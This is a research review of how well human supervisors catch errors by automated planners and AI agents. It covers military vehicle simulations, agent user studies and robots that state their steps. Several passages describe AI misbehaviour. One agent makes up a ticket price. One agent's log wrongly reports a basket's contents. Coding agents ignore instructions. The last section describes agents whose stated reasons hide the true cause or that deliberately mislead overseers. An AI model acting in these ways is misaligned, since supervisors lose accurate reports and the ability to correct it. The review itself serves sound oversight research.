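A supervisor who must approve a plan before it is carried out can prevent a mistake entirely if they recognise it. The most direct tests of this have used simulated teams of unmanned military vehicles. A planning program recommends a plan, which is sometimes wrong, and a trained volunteer accepts or rejects it. Volunteers generally make better use of the recommendations when the screen shows more of the information behind them, but it is much less certain that they reject more of the wrong ones. Volunteers rejected more wrong plans in a well-known 2016 experiment, but not in a later one that gave each person far more wrong plans to judge.

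Everyone in these experiments saw the proposed plan, because nobody can sensibly approve a plan without seeing it. The experiments test the effect of also showing the planner's reasons, the projected outcome, or the points of uncertainty.

### Reasons and uncertainty

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had participants direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of each eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted.

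*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes the displays and gives the main results. Before each mission, participants kept track of the vehicles and received four messages, two of which mattered. The simplest display showed only the plan, for example "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The second added the agent's reasons, in text and as a wheel whose wedges stood for speed, coverage and other factors. The third also marked what the agent was unsure of by making some wedges and vehicle icons transparent and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

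| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans refused | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 |

The percentages in the first row follow from the gains that Bhaskara reports. The d′ values are rough, because they come from group averages.

Participants accepted 45% of wrong plans when they saw the plan alone, but only 19% with the fullest display. They also accepted more of the right plans, so they had not simply become more likely to refuse. Showing reasons helped with both kinds of plan. Showing uncertainty significantly increased correct refusals but did not significantly change how many right plans people accepted.

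These percentages may be imprecise because each person judged only three wrong plans with each display. A single lucky guess raised a person's score by 33 percentage points.

The reasons may have been useful partly because of the kind of mistake the agent made. Suppose that the commander wants a thorough search and doesn't mind how long it takes, but the agent lacks this information and recommends its fastest boat. Someone who sees only the recommendation may not notice the conflict, which is much easier to see if the display shows that the agent chose the boat for its speed. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) also says that, without an explanation, operators may not realise that an agent has planned around a constraint that doesn't matter. Participants in this experiment had an independent standard for judging the plans, which sceptics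 think supervisors often lack.

The fuller displays didn't make participants slower or increase their workload. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, although the agent was wrong equally often with both. Chen and colleagues expected a good display to make people trust an unreliable agent less. People may trust an agent more when they can see that it recognises its own limits, which is the explanation favoured in the 2018 review.

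A convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, produced nearly the opposite pattern of trust. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while answering messages from command and watching for threats. An agent sometimes recommended changing route. It gave the recommendation alone, with a reason such as dense fog in the area, or with both a reason and the age of the report behind it.

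People accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations when they saw the reason than when they saw the recommendation alone. Adding the age of the report cancelled the benefit. It seems to have made the message ambiguous, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared. The type of message did not affect how often people rejected good recommendations. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) also reports a second experiment, in which showing the agent's reasons had little effect.

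In the experiment where reasons did help, trust tended to be lowest with the most useful message, and people rated it significantly less usable than either of the others. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, by contrast, trust and correct refusals both rose. A designer who chose a display by asking people which one they trusted could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

### Projected outcomes

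Few experiments have tested projected outcomes separately from reasons, and their results are mixed.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) followed up the work of Mercado and colleagues with a task in which participants defended a base with unmanned vehicles. People performed better with the more transparent displays, and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. They didn't report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

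It is hard to tell whether projected outcomes contributed to this. The article's abstract describes three displays: the basic plan, the plan with reasons, and the plan with reasons and uncertainty. An earlier paper by the group, which Bhaskara reviews, describes a different set, in which all three displays gave the plan and its reasons, the second added projected outcomes, and the third added projected outcomes and uncertainty. In that paper, people accepted correct plans most often with the third display and least often with the first, but Bhaskara points out that it doesn't report the statistics needed to judge these differences.

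Some of the projections in that earlier paper also added little to the reasons. For example, anyone who had read the reason "Hawk is the fastest UAV" could work out the projection that Hawk would "arrive the quickest".

Wright and colleagues tested less obvious projections in 2015. Participants chose among three routes for a team of soldiers and tried to use as few resources as possible. The simplest display coloured each route by the time or energy it would take, the second added reasons, and the third also added a bar graph projecting how each choice would affect resource use over the whole mission. In the first of two experiments, the displays made no difference to resource use. In the second, which added a robot to the team, people used the least fuel with reasons alone, more when the graph was added, and the most with the simplest display. Battery use showed no such differences. The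 graph should have been ideal for this task, so the result is evidence against showing projected outcomes. However, participants chose their own routes, so the study did not test whether they would reject a wrong plan.

A US Army experiment with a simulated ground robot also found no clear benefit. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched the robot travel with a squad of soldiers. One group saw the current state of its battery, sensors, communications and mechanical parts. A second group also saw areas that might help or hinder it, such as a zone where the enemy might fire shells. A third group saw all of this, plus the projected state of the robot's resources at the end of the route and which information was uncertain.

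The three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the questions they could all answer. One overall test found a difference (p = 0.014), but no pairwise comparison was significant, and the abstract reports no significant differences in awareness. A separate comparison of the second and third groups found no sign that showing projections and uncertainty had helped (p = 0.978).

This is weak evidence against projected outcomes. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. More importantly, its questions hardly concerned the future. Participants had to report, for example, which resources were in good condition, how many hazards were visible, or why a resource had fallen, but not what the robot would do next. The scores would therefore barely have reflected any improvement in how well people could predict the robot's behaviour.

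A later experiment in the same project did ask participants about the robot's future state. According to the 2018 review, they answered these questions better when shown projected outcomes than when shown reasons alone, and also understood the robot's reasons better. Marking uncertainty brought no further improvement. Projected outcomes can therefore help people anticipate what a machine will do. But participants in both experiments only monitored the robot, so neither result shows that people would reject more of its wrong plans.

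### More right plans accepted, but no more wrong ones refused

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave people many more wrong plans to judge. Their 131 students each completed 200 missions. For each mission, a program called the Recommender proposed one of two unmanned vehicles, and participants had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. The importance of these factors varied by mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could change a vehicle's figures.

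In half of the missions, participants saw the recommendation and the weight the Recommender gave each factor. In the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor, and bar graphs showing how it had worked this out. The graphs included the conditions it had taken into account and their projected effects. Because the fuller display added reasons and projected outcomes together, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

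The Recommender was wrong in a quarter of the missions, because it left out a condition, miscalculated its effect, or did both. An attentive participant could find these errors on the fuller display. For example, if the Recommender had left out rain on one vehicle's route, the map would show the rain but no rain symbol would appear above that vehicle's bar. Some errors were too small to change which vehicle was better, so participants couldn't simply refuse every recommendation that contained one.

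With the fuller display, people accepted significantly more correct recommendations but did not reject more of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, increased, but so did their bias towards agreeing with the Recommender. They also made correct decisions faster, reported less workload, and rated the Recommender as more trustworthy and usable.

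Sensitivity can rise in this way even if people accept just as many wrong plans. Suppose they accept 87% of right plans instead of 80%, but still refuse 60% of wrong ones. Then d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.38. This is an improvement, because people reject fewer right plans, but they don't catch any more wrong ones. Chen and colleagues wanted supervisors to accept more accurate plans and override more inaccurate ones, and this display achieved only the first.

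Each person in the later experiment judged about 25 wrong recommendations with each display, compared with three in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. The later experiment is therefore unlikely to have missed a gain as large as the 26-percentage-point rise in correct refusals that Mercado and colleagues found between the simplest display and the fullest.

Much of the difference may come from the kind of mistake participants had to catch. In the earlier experiment, they could compare the agent's reasons with their orders. In the later one, they had to find a fault in the program's calculations using a graph that contained the same fault. The graph also put a green border around the vehicle that the Recommender rated better on each factor, and the rating was sometimes wrong. As sceptics had warned, a projection from the same software as the plan can make a mistake look more convincing.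 But the displays also differed in other ways, and only Mercado and colleagues told participants what the agent was uncertain about.

Some related experiments are less encouraging still. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two of their group's earlier studies, in which more transparency again helped people accept right advice more than it helped them refuse wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency led people to refuse fewer wrong recommendations and made them worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues' model recommends showing projected outcomes, but Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, cites that experiment as evidence that showing them may lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much.

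Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether confidence labels would help. For about half of their participants, the Recommender labelled each proposal "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". Participants learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence. When the label was "somewhat confident", people refused more of the wrong proposals, but they also refused more of the right ones and took longer to decide. Their ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones did not change significantly, and people who saw the labels did no better overall than people who didn't. The fuller display didn't help people use the labels better.

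Confidence ratings did help pilots in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter on advice about ice on aircraft. Pilots who saw how confident the system was at each moment followed bad advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by automatically doing the opposite. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the less confident advice was still right more often than not, so somebody who always refused it would have done worse.

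### What the reviews count as success

The reviews are more favourable overall than these results. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review of 17 experiments, which found a general trend towards better awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Tatasciore and colleagues cite this review and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens to support a similar conclusion, that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down.

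But as the 2024 experiment shows, people can become more accurate in this sense without catching more mistakes. Of the five studies in Bhaskara's 2017 review, only those by Mercado and colleagues and Wright and colleagues gave separate results for wrong recommendations. Bhaskara concluded that giving reasons often improved performance, but adding further information did not reliably help and sometimes made performance worse.

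### From simulated missions to real supervision

Most of these participants were not professionals, and experienced supervisors might notice mistakes that students miss. Van de Merwe and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with an automated collision-avoidance system, using four displays that gave different amounts of information about its decisions, planned manoeuvres, reasoning and inputs. The navigators understood the situation better with the more transparent displays, without extra workload. In heavy traffic, these displays also helped them maintain their understanding of the system's reasoning.

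However, the navigators needed more time to understand the system's decisions and planned manoeuvres when the display included its reasoning. This may hardly matter on the open sea, but in a crowded channel the navigator may have to act before they have finished reading. Van de Merwe and colleagues measured awareness, workload and time to understand the system, so their experiment doesn't show whether navigators would overrule more bad manoeuvres.

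Tatasciore and colleagues report that studies of experts in other fields, including nuclear power plant control, have generally found that transparency improves performance. They also note that experts often supervise automation continuously and intervene when necessary, instead of responding to isolated proposals. Supervisors who work this way must first notice that there is a decision to make.

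Correcting a wrong plan is easier in the simulated missions than in real operations. One of the two plans is right, so rejecting the wrong one selects the right one. A real supervisor who rejects a plan may have to devise another, and might accept a doubtful plan because they have nothing better. Participants in the 2024 experiment also found out after every mission whether they and the Recommender had been right. In real operations, people may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked.

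Study participants may also differ from a system's eventual users. Chen describes a study of people from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, in which the effect of transparency depended significantly on culture. The Taiwanese participants were more inclined to accept recommendations from an agent that revealed little about itself. A display that improves decisions in one country may therefore need to be changed, or paired with different training, in another.

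The biggest difference is probably how often the planner is wrong. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, and people with the fullest display accepted 89% of right plans and refused 81% of wrong ones. At those rates, a supervisor who reviewed 1,000 plans would refuse 304 wrong ones and 69 right ones, so about four refusals in five would be justified. If a better planner were wrong only once in 100 plans, the same supervisor would refuse 8 wrong plans and 109 right ones in 1,000. About 14 of every 15 refusals would then be mistakes, and the supervisor would have good reason to start refusing less often.

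A 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, described by Tatasciore and colleagues, suggests that the reliability of automation affects how people use its display. The researchers told participants before each block of missions how reliable the automation would be. A more transparent display led people to refuse more wrong advice when reliability was low but not when it was high, perhaps because they then examined the extra information less closely. More transparent displays may therefore help people least in catching mistakes by highly reliable planners, which are the ones organisations are most willing to use.

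## Do users catch the errors of software agents?

The volunteers in the military simulations had training, and their job was to judge the planner. People who ask an agent to book a repair or write some code usually just want it done. They often miss about half of its errors or more, even when they can read its plan, approve its actions or review its work. But most of the evidence comes from people reviewing finished work, so it bears only indirectly on whether seeing a plan in advance would help.

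### Trusting and editing a plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation, without spending real money. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, another could check and change each action along the way, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

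Three of the six plans were flawed. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both exchanges under one main step, but the agent took only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A user could have prevented this by splitting the step in two. The credit-card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number. The repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the agent's available actions, and in one automatic run the agent requested the same repair twice.

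The table gives the researchers' rating of each plan, the share of people who trusted it among those who couldn't edit it, and how often each group got a correct result.

| Task | Plan rating (out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Success: no involvement | Success: editing | Success: checking actions | Success: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
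| Book a TV repair | 3 | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 96% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 85% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted the answer as well calibrated if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Someone who trusted all six plans would also have scored 0.50. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the sound plans and 87% trusted the flawed ones, so by this measure they couldn't tell the two apart.

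This scoring is a little harsh on users, because trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. Among people who left everything to the agent, the flawed credit-card plan still led to a correct result for 78%, while the sound plan for the Japan trip did so for only 6%. Someone who correctly predicted that the trip would go wrong would have lost a point for distrusting a sound plan. The currency plan is a clearer test because it never worked unless someone edited it. Of the people who couldn't edit it, 84% still trusted it.

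The currency plan is also the kind that worries sceptics, because it reads well and its fault is hard to spot. It lists both exchanges in the right order and with the right amounts. To see the problem, a user has to know how the agent turns steps into actions. The tutorial explained the format of the plans, but a user's existing knowledge of changing money would not have helped.

He and colleagues asked all four groups whether they trusted the plan, so the people who couldn't edit it presumably saw it too. The experiment therefore tests what people gain from editing a plan they can already read. Testing whether reading the plan helps would have required another group that never saw it.

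Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. They were rated 3.8 without editing, and 3.6 and 3.7 in the two groups that could edit. Of the 121 people in those groups, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times, but used the split button only 126 times, though splitting a step would have fixed the currency plan.

Some of the harm probably came from users deleting steps that looked unnecessary. The alarm task was to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday, but move Thursday's to 8:00 in the evening. The plan's steps were to set the weekday alarms, cancel Thursday's and then set a new one. A user could easily think that the last step replaces Thursday's alarm, delete the cancellation, and end up with two alarms on Thursday. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed. Another found the planning stage hard and wrote, "I mostly left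 the default plans (they looked fine)."

Editing had a significant effect on success in only two tasks. It raised success by about 12 percentage points with the flawed currency plan and lowered it by about 14 points with the correct alarm plan. If these effects held for all flawed and correct plans, editing would raise overall success only when more than half of the agent's plans were flawed. Two tasks are too few to give a precise threshold, but the trade-off is general, because users can't improve a perfect plan but can make it worse, and more of an agent's plans are perfect as the agent improves.

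People who could edit the plans were less confident in them and found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. Their lower confidence didn't make them significantly better at telling which plans to trust, although it could be an advantage when so many people trust a plan that can't work.

### Approving each action

Users who could check the agent's actions saw each one on a card before the agent carried it out. A card might show a payment, with the two accounts and the amount. The user could approve the action, tell the agent what to change, or fill in a different action by hand. The card is closer to a planned-action display than the written plan is, because it shows exactly what the agent will do next.

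Checking clearly helped with the Japan trip. The plan was sound, but when the agent had to choose among several itineraries, it often picked one that didn't fit the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could. Both groups could compare the agent's choice with the task description, which listed the places to visit and gave a date for one of them. Even with checking, more than three-quarters ended up with a wrong result. Checking had no significant effect on success in the other tasks.

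In the currency task, checking the agent's actions without editing its plan didn't help anybody. The agent correctly proposed to buy 10,000 euros, but then stopped without selling the dollars. Approving actions one at a time can reveal a wrong action but not a missing one, because users see only the actions the agent proposes. A user who noticed the omission afterwards couldn't fix it, because the system didn't allow changes to the plan once the agent had started.

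People also trusted wrong results after the agent had finished. In the group that left everything to the agent, the trip was wrong for 94% of people, but only 37% judged the result correctly, so most accepted a trip that didn't match the request. Neither editing the plan nor checking the actions significantly improved how well people judged the results across the six tasks.

The results may differ with a current agent. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared. Even with a sound plan, it got about one task in three wrong. A better model would make fewer mistakes, and the rule of one action per step, which caused the flaw in the currency plan, was specific to this system. Participants were also spending imaginary money from somebody else's account, and they earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. People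 would probably read a plan more carefully if the agent were moving their own savings.

### Choices that the plan leaves open

The first of the three Magentic-UI studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a much more capable system on real websites. Twelve employees of a large technology company, who all already knew how such agents work, ran three tasks at once. They had the editable plan and live browser described earlier, and could try again if they didn't like the result.

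The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems. The researchers marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless the user had asked for something else.

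The aquarium task shows how an error can get past a user who has read the plan. In six attempts, the agent reached the website, couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and made up an estimate. The plan couldn't have shown this. Three of the six users noticed the error, but none of those three reached the correct answer.

Other choices were even easier to miss. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent happened to ask about it and the other because they were watching the browser at the right moment. One user saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. That user recognised a problem but failed at the next step, the decision to intervene.

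The trace can also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the basket when the basket on the website held only two, and the user read the log and believed it.

This study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have done worse without the plan, the live browser or the log. Experienced users who had all three still let many small but important errors through. Most of these errors came from choices the agent made along the way, so a better plan at the start would have prevented them only if the user had thought to specify, for example, what to do if a price was missing.

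### Reviewing a finished answer

In the other two Magentic-UI studies, people judged whether the agent's answer was right after it had finished, so there was nothing left to anticipate. The studies test whether people recognise an error when they look for one, which a supervisor also has to do when reading a plan. But a finished answer comes with evidence that a plan lacks, such as screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

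The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed the main steps and their order. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests to the museum. The researchers made all three by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each display.

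| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart is the display most like a plan, since it gives the sequence of steps without much detail. People did worst with it when the agent's answer was wrong. One person who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can take the right steps and still misread a price in one of them, and a flowchart doesn't show that.

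The numbers are too small to show whether people catch more errors with the specification than with the flowchart. The percentages imply that people judged 9 of 23 wrong answers correctly with the flowchart and 15 of 23 with the specification, a gap that could arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.14). Each display also had its own set of tasks, and some sets may have been harder. With the specification, people spent over two minutes longer per answer and went back to the agent's full trace more often, partly because they were confused by seeing requirements without how the agent had met them. This extra reading may have helped them as much as the specification did.

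For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. Clicking a requirement showed the passage and screenshot that supported it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. The answers came from an agent running on GPT-5, a leading model at the time.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271 (g = −0.65). Accuracy over all answers hardly changed, at 77% instead of 73% (g = 0.18). When people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence in it higher, at 4.8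 out of 7 instead of 3.6 (g = 0.85).

The small gain in accuracy came from people accepting more of the right answers. The reported percentages and average ratings imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the standard trace and 13 with the new interface, while they accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the trace and all 24 with the new interface. The new interface therefore didn't help them catch more errors, and it made them surer about the 11 they missed. Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle planner had a similar effect, in that people accepted more right recommendations but didn't refuse more wrong ones.

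With so few participants, the true effects could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no gain. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces, and few people would go to such trouble for an everyday question.

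The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. Each tick was based on what the agent reported, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement. Here again, the check came from the same source as the error. Other participants worried about what the agent hadn't looked at. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." An agent that compares three hotels and misses a cheaper fourth may still get every fact in its answer right.

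### Silent defects in code

In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants judged it afterwards. Each of the 36 participants had six tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed the automatic checks in the other two. When the code failed, the checks displayed a comment explaining the problem. The code had to pass these checks before participants could submit it, and they knew that the checks covered only the basics.

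People readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since a message described the fault and the task couldn't continue without a repair. But they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The difference suggests that people can deal with an agent's errors once something points to them, and that their main difficulty is knowing when and where to look.

The rate of 39% is a poor guide to code in general, because it depended heavily on the defect. People fixed only 8% of the defects in one task but 75% in a billing task. The billing program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the example provided nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal this error, but somebody who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and know something was wrong.

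A plan might have revealed the same defect earlier, depending on its wording. An attentive user could have objected if the agent had said it would leave refunded charges out of the total, but a plan to "account for refunds" would have looked right even though the code was wrong. The study didn't test this, but the example shows why users still have to test a program after approving a sensible plan for it.

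Knowledge of programming helped people catch the defects. The six beginners fixed 17% of them, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills of the job they supervise, and suggest that practice with agents is a poor substitute for those skills.

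After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants the results for their solutions, including any defects they had missed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the improvement. They were no more likely to check the code than before (over 90% did some extra checking in both rounds), but they recognised far more of the defects. Users outside the laboratory would rarely get such feedback, because nobody marks their work and a silent defect may not surface for months.

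A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. If this is right, a single success is enough to make people relax, which would be a serious problem with an agent that is right 99 times out of 100. But the 11 cases came from six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Overall, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

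People were highly confident whether or not they had fixed the defect, but their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed, and only one did the reverse. People also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), although some of that time must have gone on repairing it. It might therefore be more useful for an interface to ask users what they checked than to ask whether they are sure.

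### When users step in

These studies count the errors people missed. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, looked instead at the moments when people intervened. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operated their web browser. Half the tasks were assigned, such as finding a used car, and participants chose the other half. They could pause the agent at any step, act in its place and hand control back.

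People often stepped in because the agent had made a visible mistake, such as clicking on the wrong thing or choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. Sometimes it repeated the same useless action until somebody stopped it. People also stepped in to help with things the agent couldn't manage, such as awkward menus and CAPTCHAs.

In other cases, the agent was heading for a result the user didn't want. It might ignore a $100 limit on a pair of shoes. Sometimes the user hadn't stated the preference and discovered it only by watching the agent. Participants who had asked for toothpaste realised they cared about the brand when they saw the agent choosing one. These users are in a much stronger position than the supervisors of a flight planner, because only they know which toothpaste they want. A plan that named the brand would have given them the same chance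 to object before the agent started shopping.

Some interventions did depend on foresight. Users occasionally stopped the agent before it made a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo. This happened mostly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors. They seem to have anticipated the mistake because they had seen it before, and learning what an agent will do this way means going through errors and repeated work first.

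Users also differed in how they supervised. One group hardly ever intervened. Another stepped in late and tended to finish the job themselves. A third intervened often and took turns with the agent, and a fourth made short, early corrections and handed control back. The study covered only 20 people and doesn't show which approach caught the most errors. Someone who never intervened may have missed every mistake or had an agent that made none.

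Huq and colleagues then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. Their best model was right on 85% of steps, but because interventions were rare, a rule that never predicted one was right just as often. The model was considerably better than the rule at identifying the steps where users intervened, though still far from reliable. The researchers built such a predictor into the agent, so that it asked for input only when an intervention seemed likely. The 16 people who tried this version rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier one.

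Higher ratings don't show that people caught more errors. The method also has a weakness here, because the model learns when people intervene rather than when the agent is wrong. If everybody missed an error, nobody intervened, so the training data mark that step as one where the agent should carry on. An agent that follows such a model will tend to ask about mistakes that users would have noticed anyway, and not about ones they would miss, such as the made-up ticket price.

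## Does the agent do what it announced?

A user can approve a sensible plan and still get the wrong result if the agent does something else. Most of the experiments with human observers avoided this problem by using displays that matched what the machine was going to do. Outside an experiment, that match isn't guaranteed, and a supervisor who relies on an inaccurate display may be worse off than one who watches the machine.

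### How a plan and an action come apart

An agent can depart from its announced plan for several reasons, and a watcher can notice some of them much more easily than others.

| Why they differ | Example | What a watcher could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes its plan | It plans to buy Saturday tickets, finds none left and buys Sunday ones | The change, if the display updates before the purchase |
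| The agent fails to carry out its plan | A robot writes that it will pick up the soup, then picks up the cream cheese | The mistake, once the hand nears the wrong object |
| A separate process produces the display | A program that describes a robot's movements announces a stop at the elbow, but the controller continues to the shoulder | The mismatch, once the arm passes the elbow |
| The stated reasons omit what drove the choice | An agent picks a hotel because it is first on the list, and writes that it has the best location | Nothing, because the agent books the hotel it announced |
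| The agent misleads | An agent set up to favour one insurer announces a neutral comparison | Perhaps nothing, unless the watcher has another source of information |

Users often want an agent to change its plan, since one that stuck to Saturday would buy nothing. But the user approved Saturday, so the agent should ask again before it pays. For the same reason, a fair measure of display fidelity would compare each action with the last plan the person had time to read.

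Failures of execution are much easier to see in robots than in software. Anyone at the table can see a robot's hand close around the cream cheese, but a user may not see what a software agent enters in a form. Even when people can see the machine, a display produced separately from its actions can be dangerous, as when a vehicle wrongly signals that pedestrians can cross.

An omitted reason is the hardest to notice because the action matches the announcement. Deliberately misleading displays can look just like honest mistakes. To catch either, a supervisor needs a source the agent didn't write, such as the full list of hotels or the insurer's contract.

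### Why average fidelity misleads

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and its display is wrong for five of the harmful ones. Display fidelity is 995/1,000, or 99.5%, yet the display fails to show half of the harmful actions in advance.

If the display showed only five of ten harmful actions, a supervisor who stopped every harmful action shown would still miss the other five. A supervisor who caught 41% of announced errors, as in the earlier example of a four-link chain, would stop only about two of the ten.

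Another agent's display might be wrong about 50 of 1,000 actions, with all 50 errors on harmless actions. Its fidelity is only 95%, but it correctly announces all ten harmful actions, so it's the better display for a supervisor.

A tester who compared 100 of the first agent's actions, chosen at random, with what its display had shown would have a 59% chance of finding no mismatch. Testers would learn more by checking only the harmful actions, where fidelity is 50% for the first display and 100% for the second. This is harder because harmful actions are rare and testers may have to create situations that provoke them.

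Display errors may be more common when an agent is about to do something harmful, because an unfamiliar situation can make the agent both act badly and describe its next action less accurately.

Averages can hide a pattern like this in practice. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 6,541 sets of code changes by coding agents in 268 software projects with the projects' written instructions to the agents. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 testable instructions, but the instructions split sharply into those the agents always followed and those they never followed. A developer who expected any given instruction to work about six times in ten would have badly misjudged many of them. The paper studied instructions given to agents rather than the agents' own plans, but plans could easily show the same split.

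### Robots that write out their steps

When a robot states its next steps before moving, researchers can check whether it follows them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a controller that does this on ten simulated tasks, such as putting soup and butter in a basket. On these familiar tasks, the written plans were always right. Most failures happened because the robot's movements didn't carry out the plan, as when it reached for the soup and grasped the cream cheese. A supervisor who read only the plan would have had no warning of these failures.

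Wu and colleagues then added a check before each movement. The controller generated up to ten possible movements, a simulator predicted the result of each, and a model that can interpret images assessed whether the result matched the written step. The robot carried out the first movement that passed. With this check, it succeeded in 94–97% of runs on familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, it did better than the alternatives but still failed more than half the time.

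The check had an advantage a real robot wouldn't have, because the predictions came from the same simulator the robot was working in. Wu and colleagues also reported how often the robot completed its task, which isn't quite the same as how often it did what it had written.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, measured how well a robot's movements matched the ones it announced. For each short movement, the robot stated in numbers how far its hand would move and turn, whether the gripper would be open or closed, and where the gripper would end up in the camera image. The gripper matched its stated open or closed setting only 69.8% of the time. This rose to 91.8% after the researchers trained the controller to favour movements that agreed with the stated ones.

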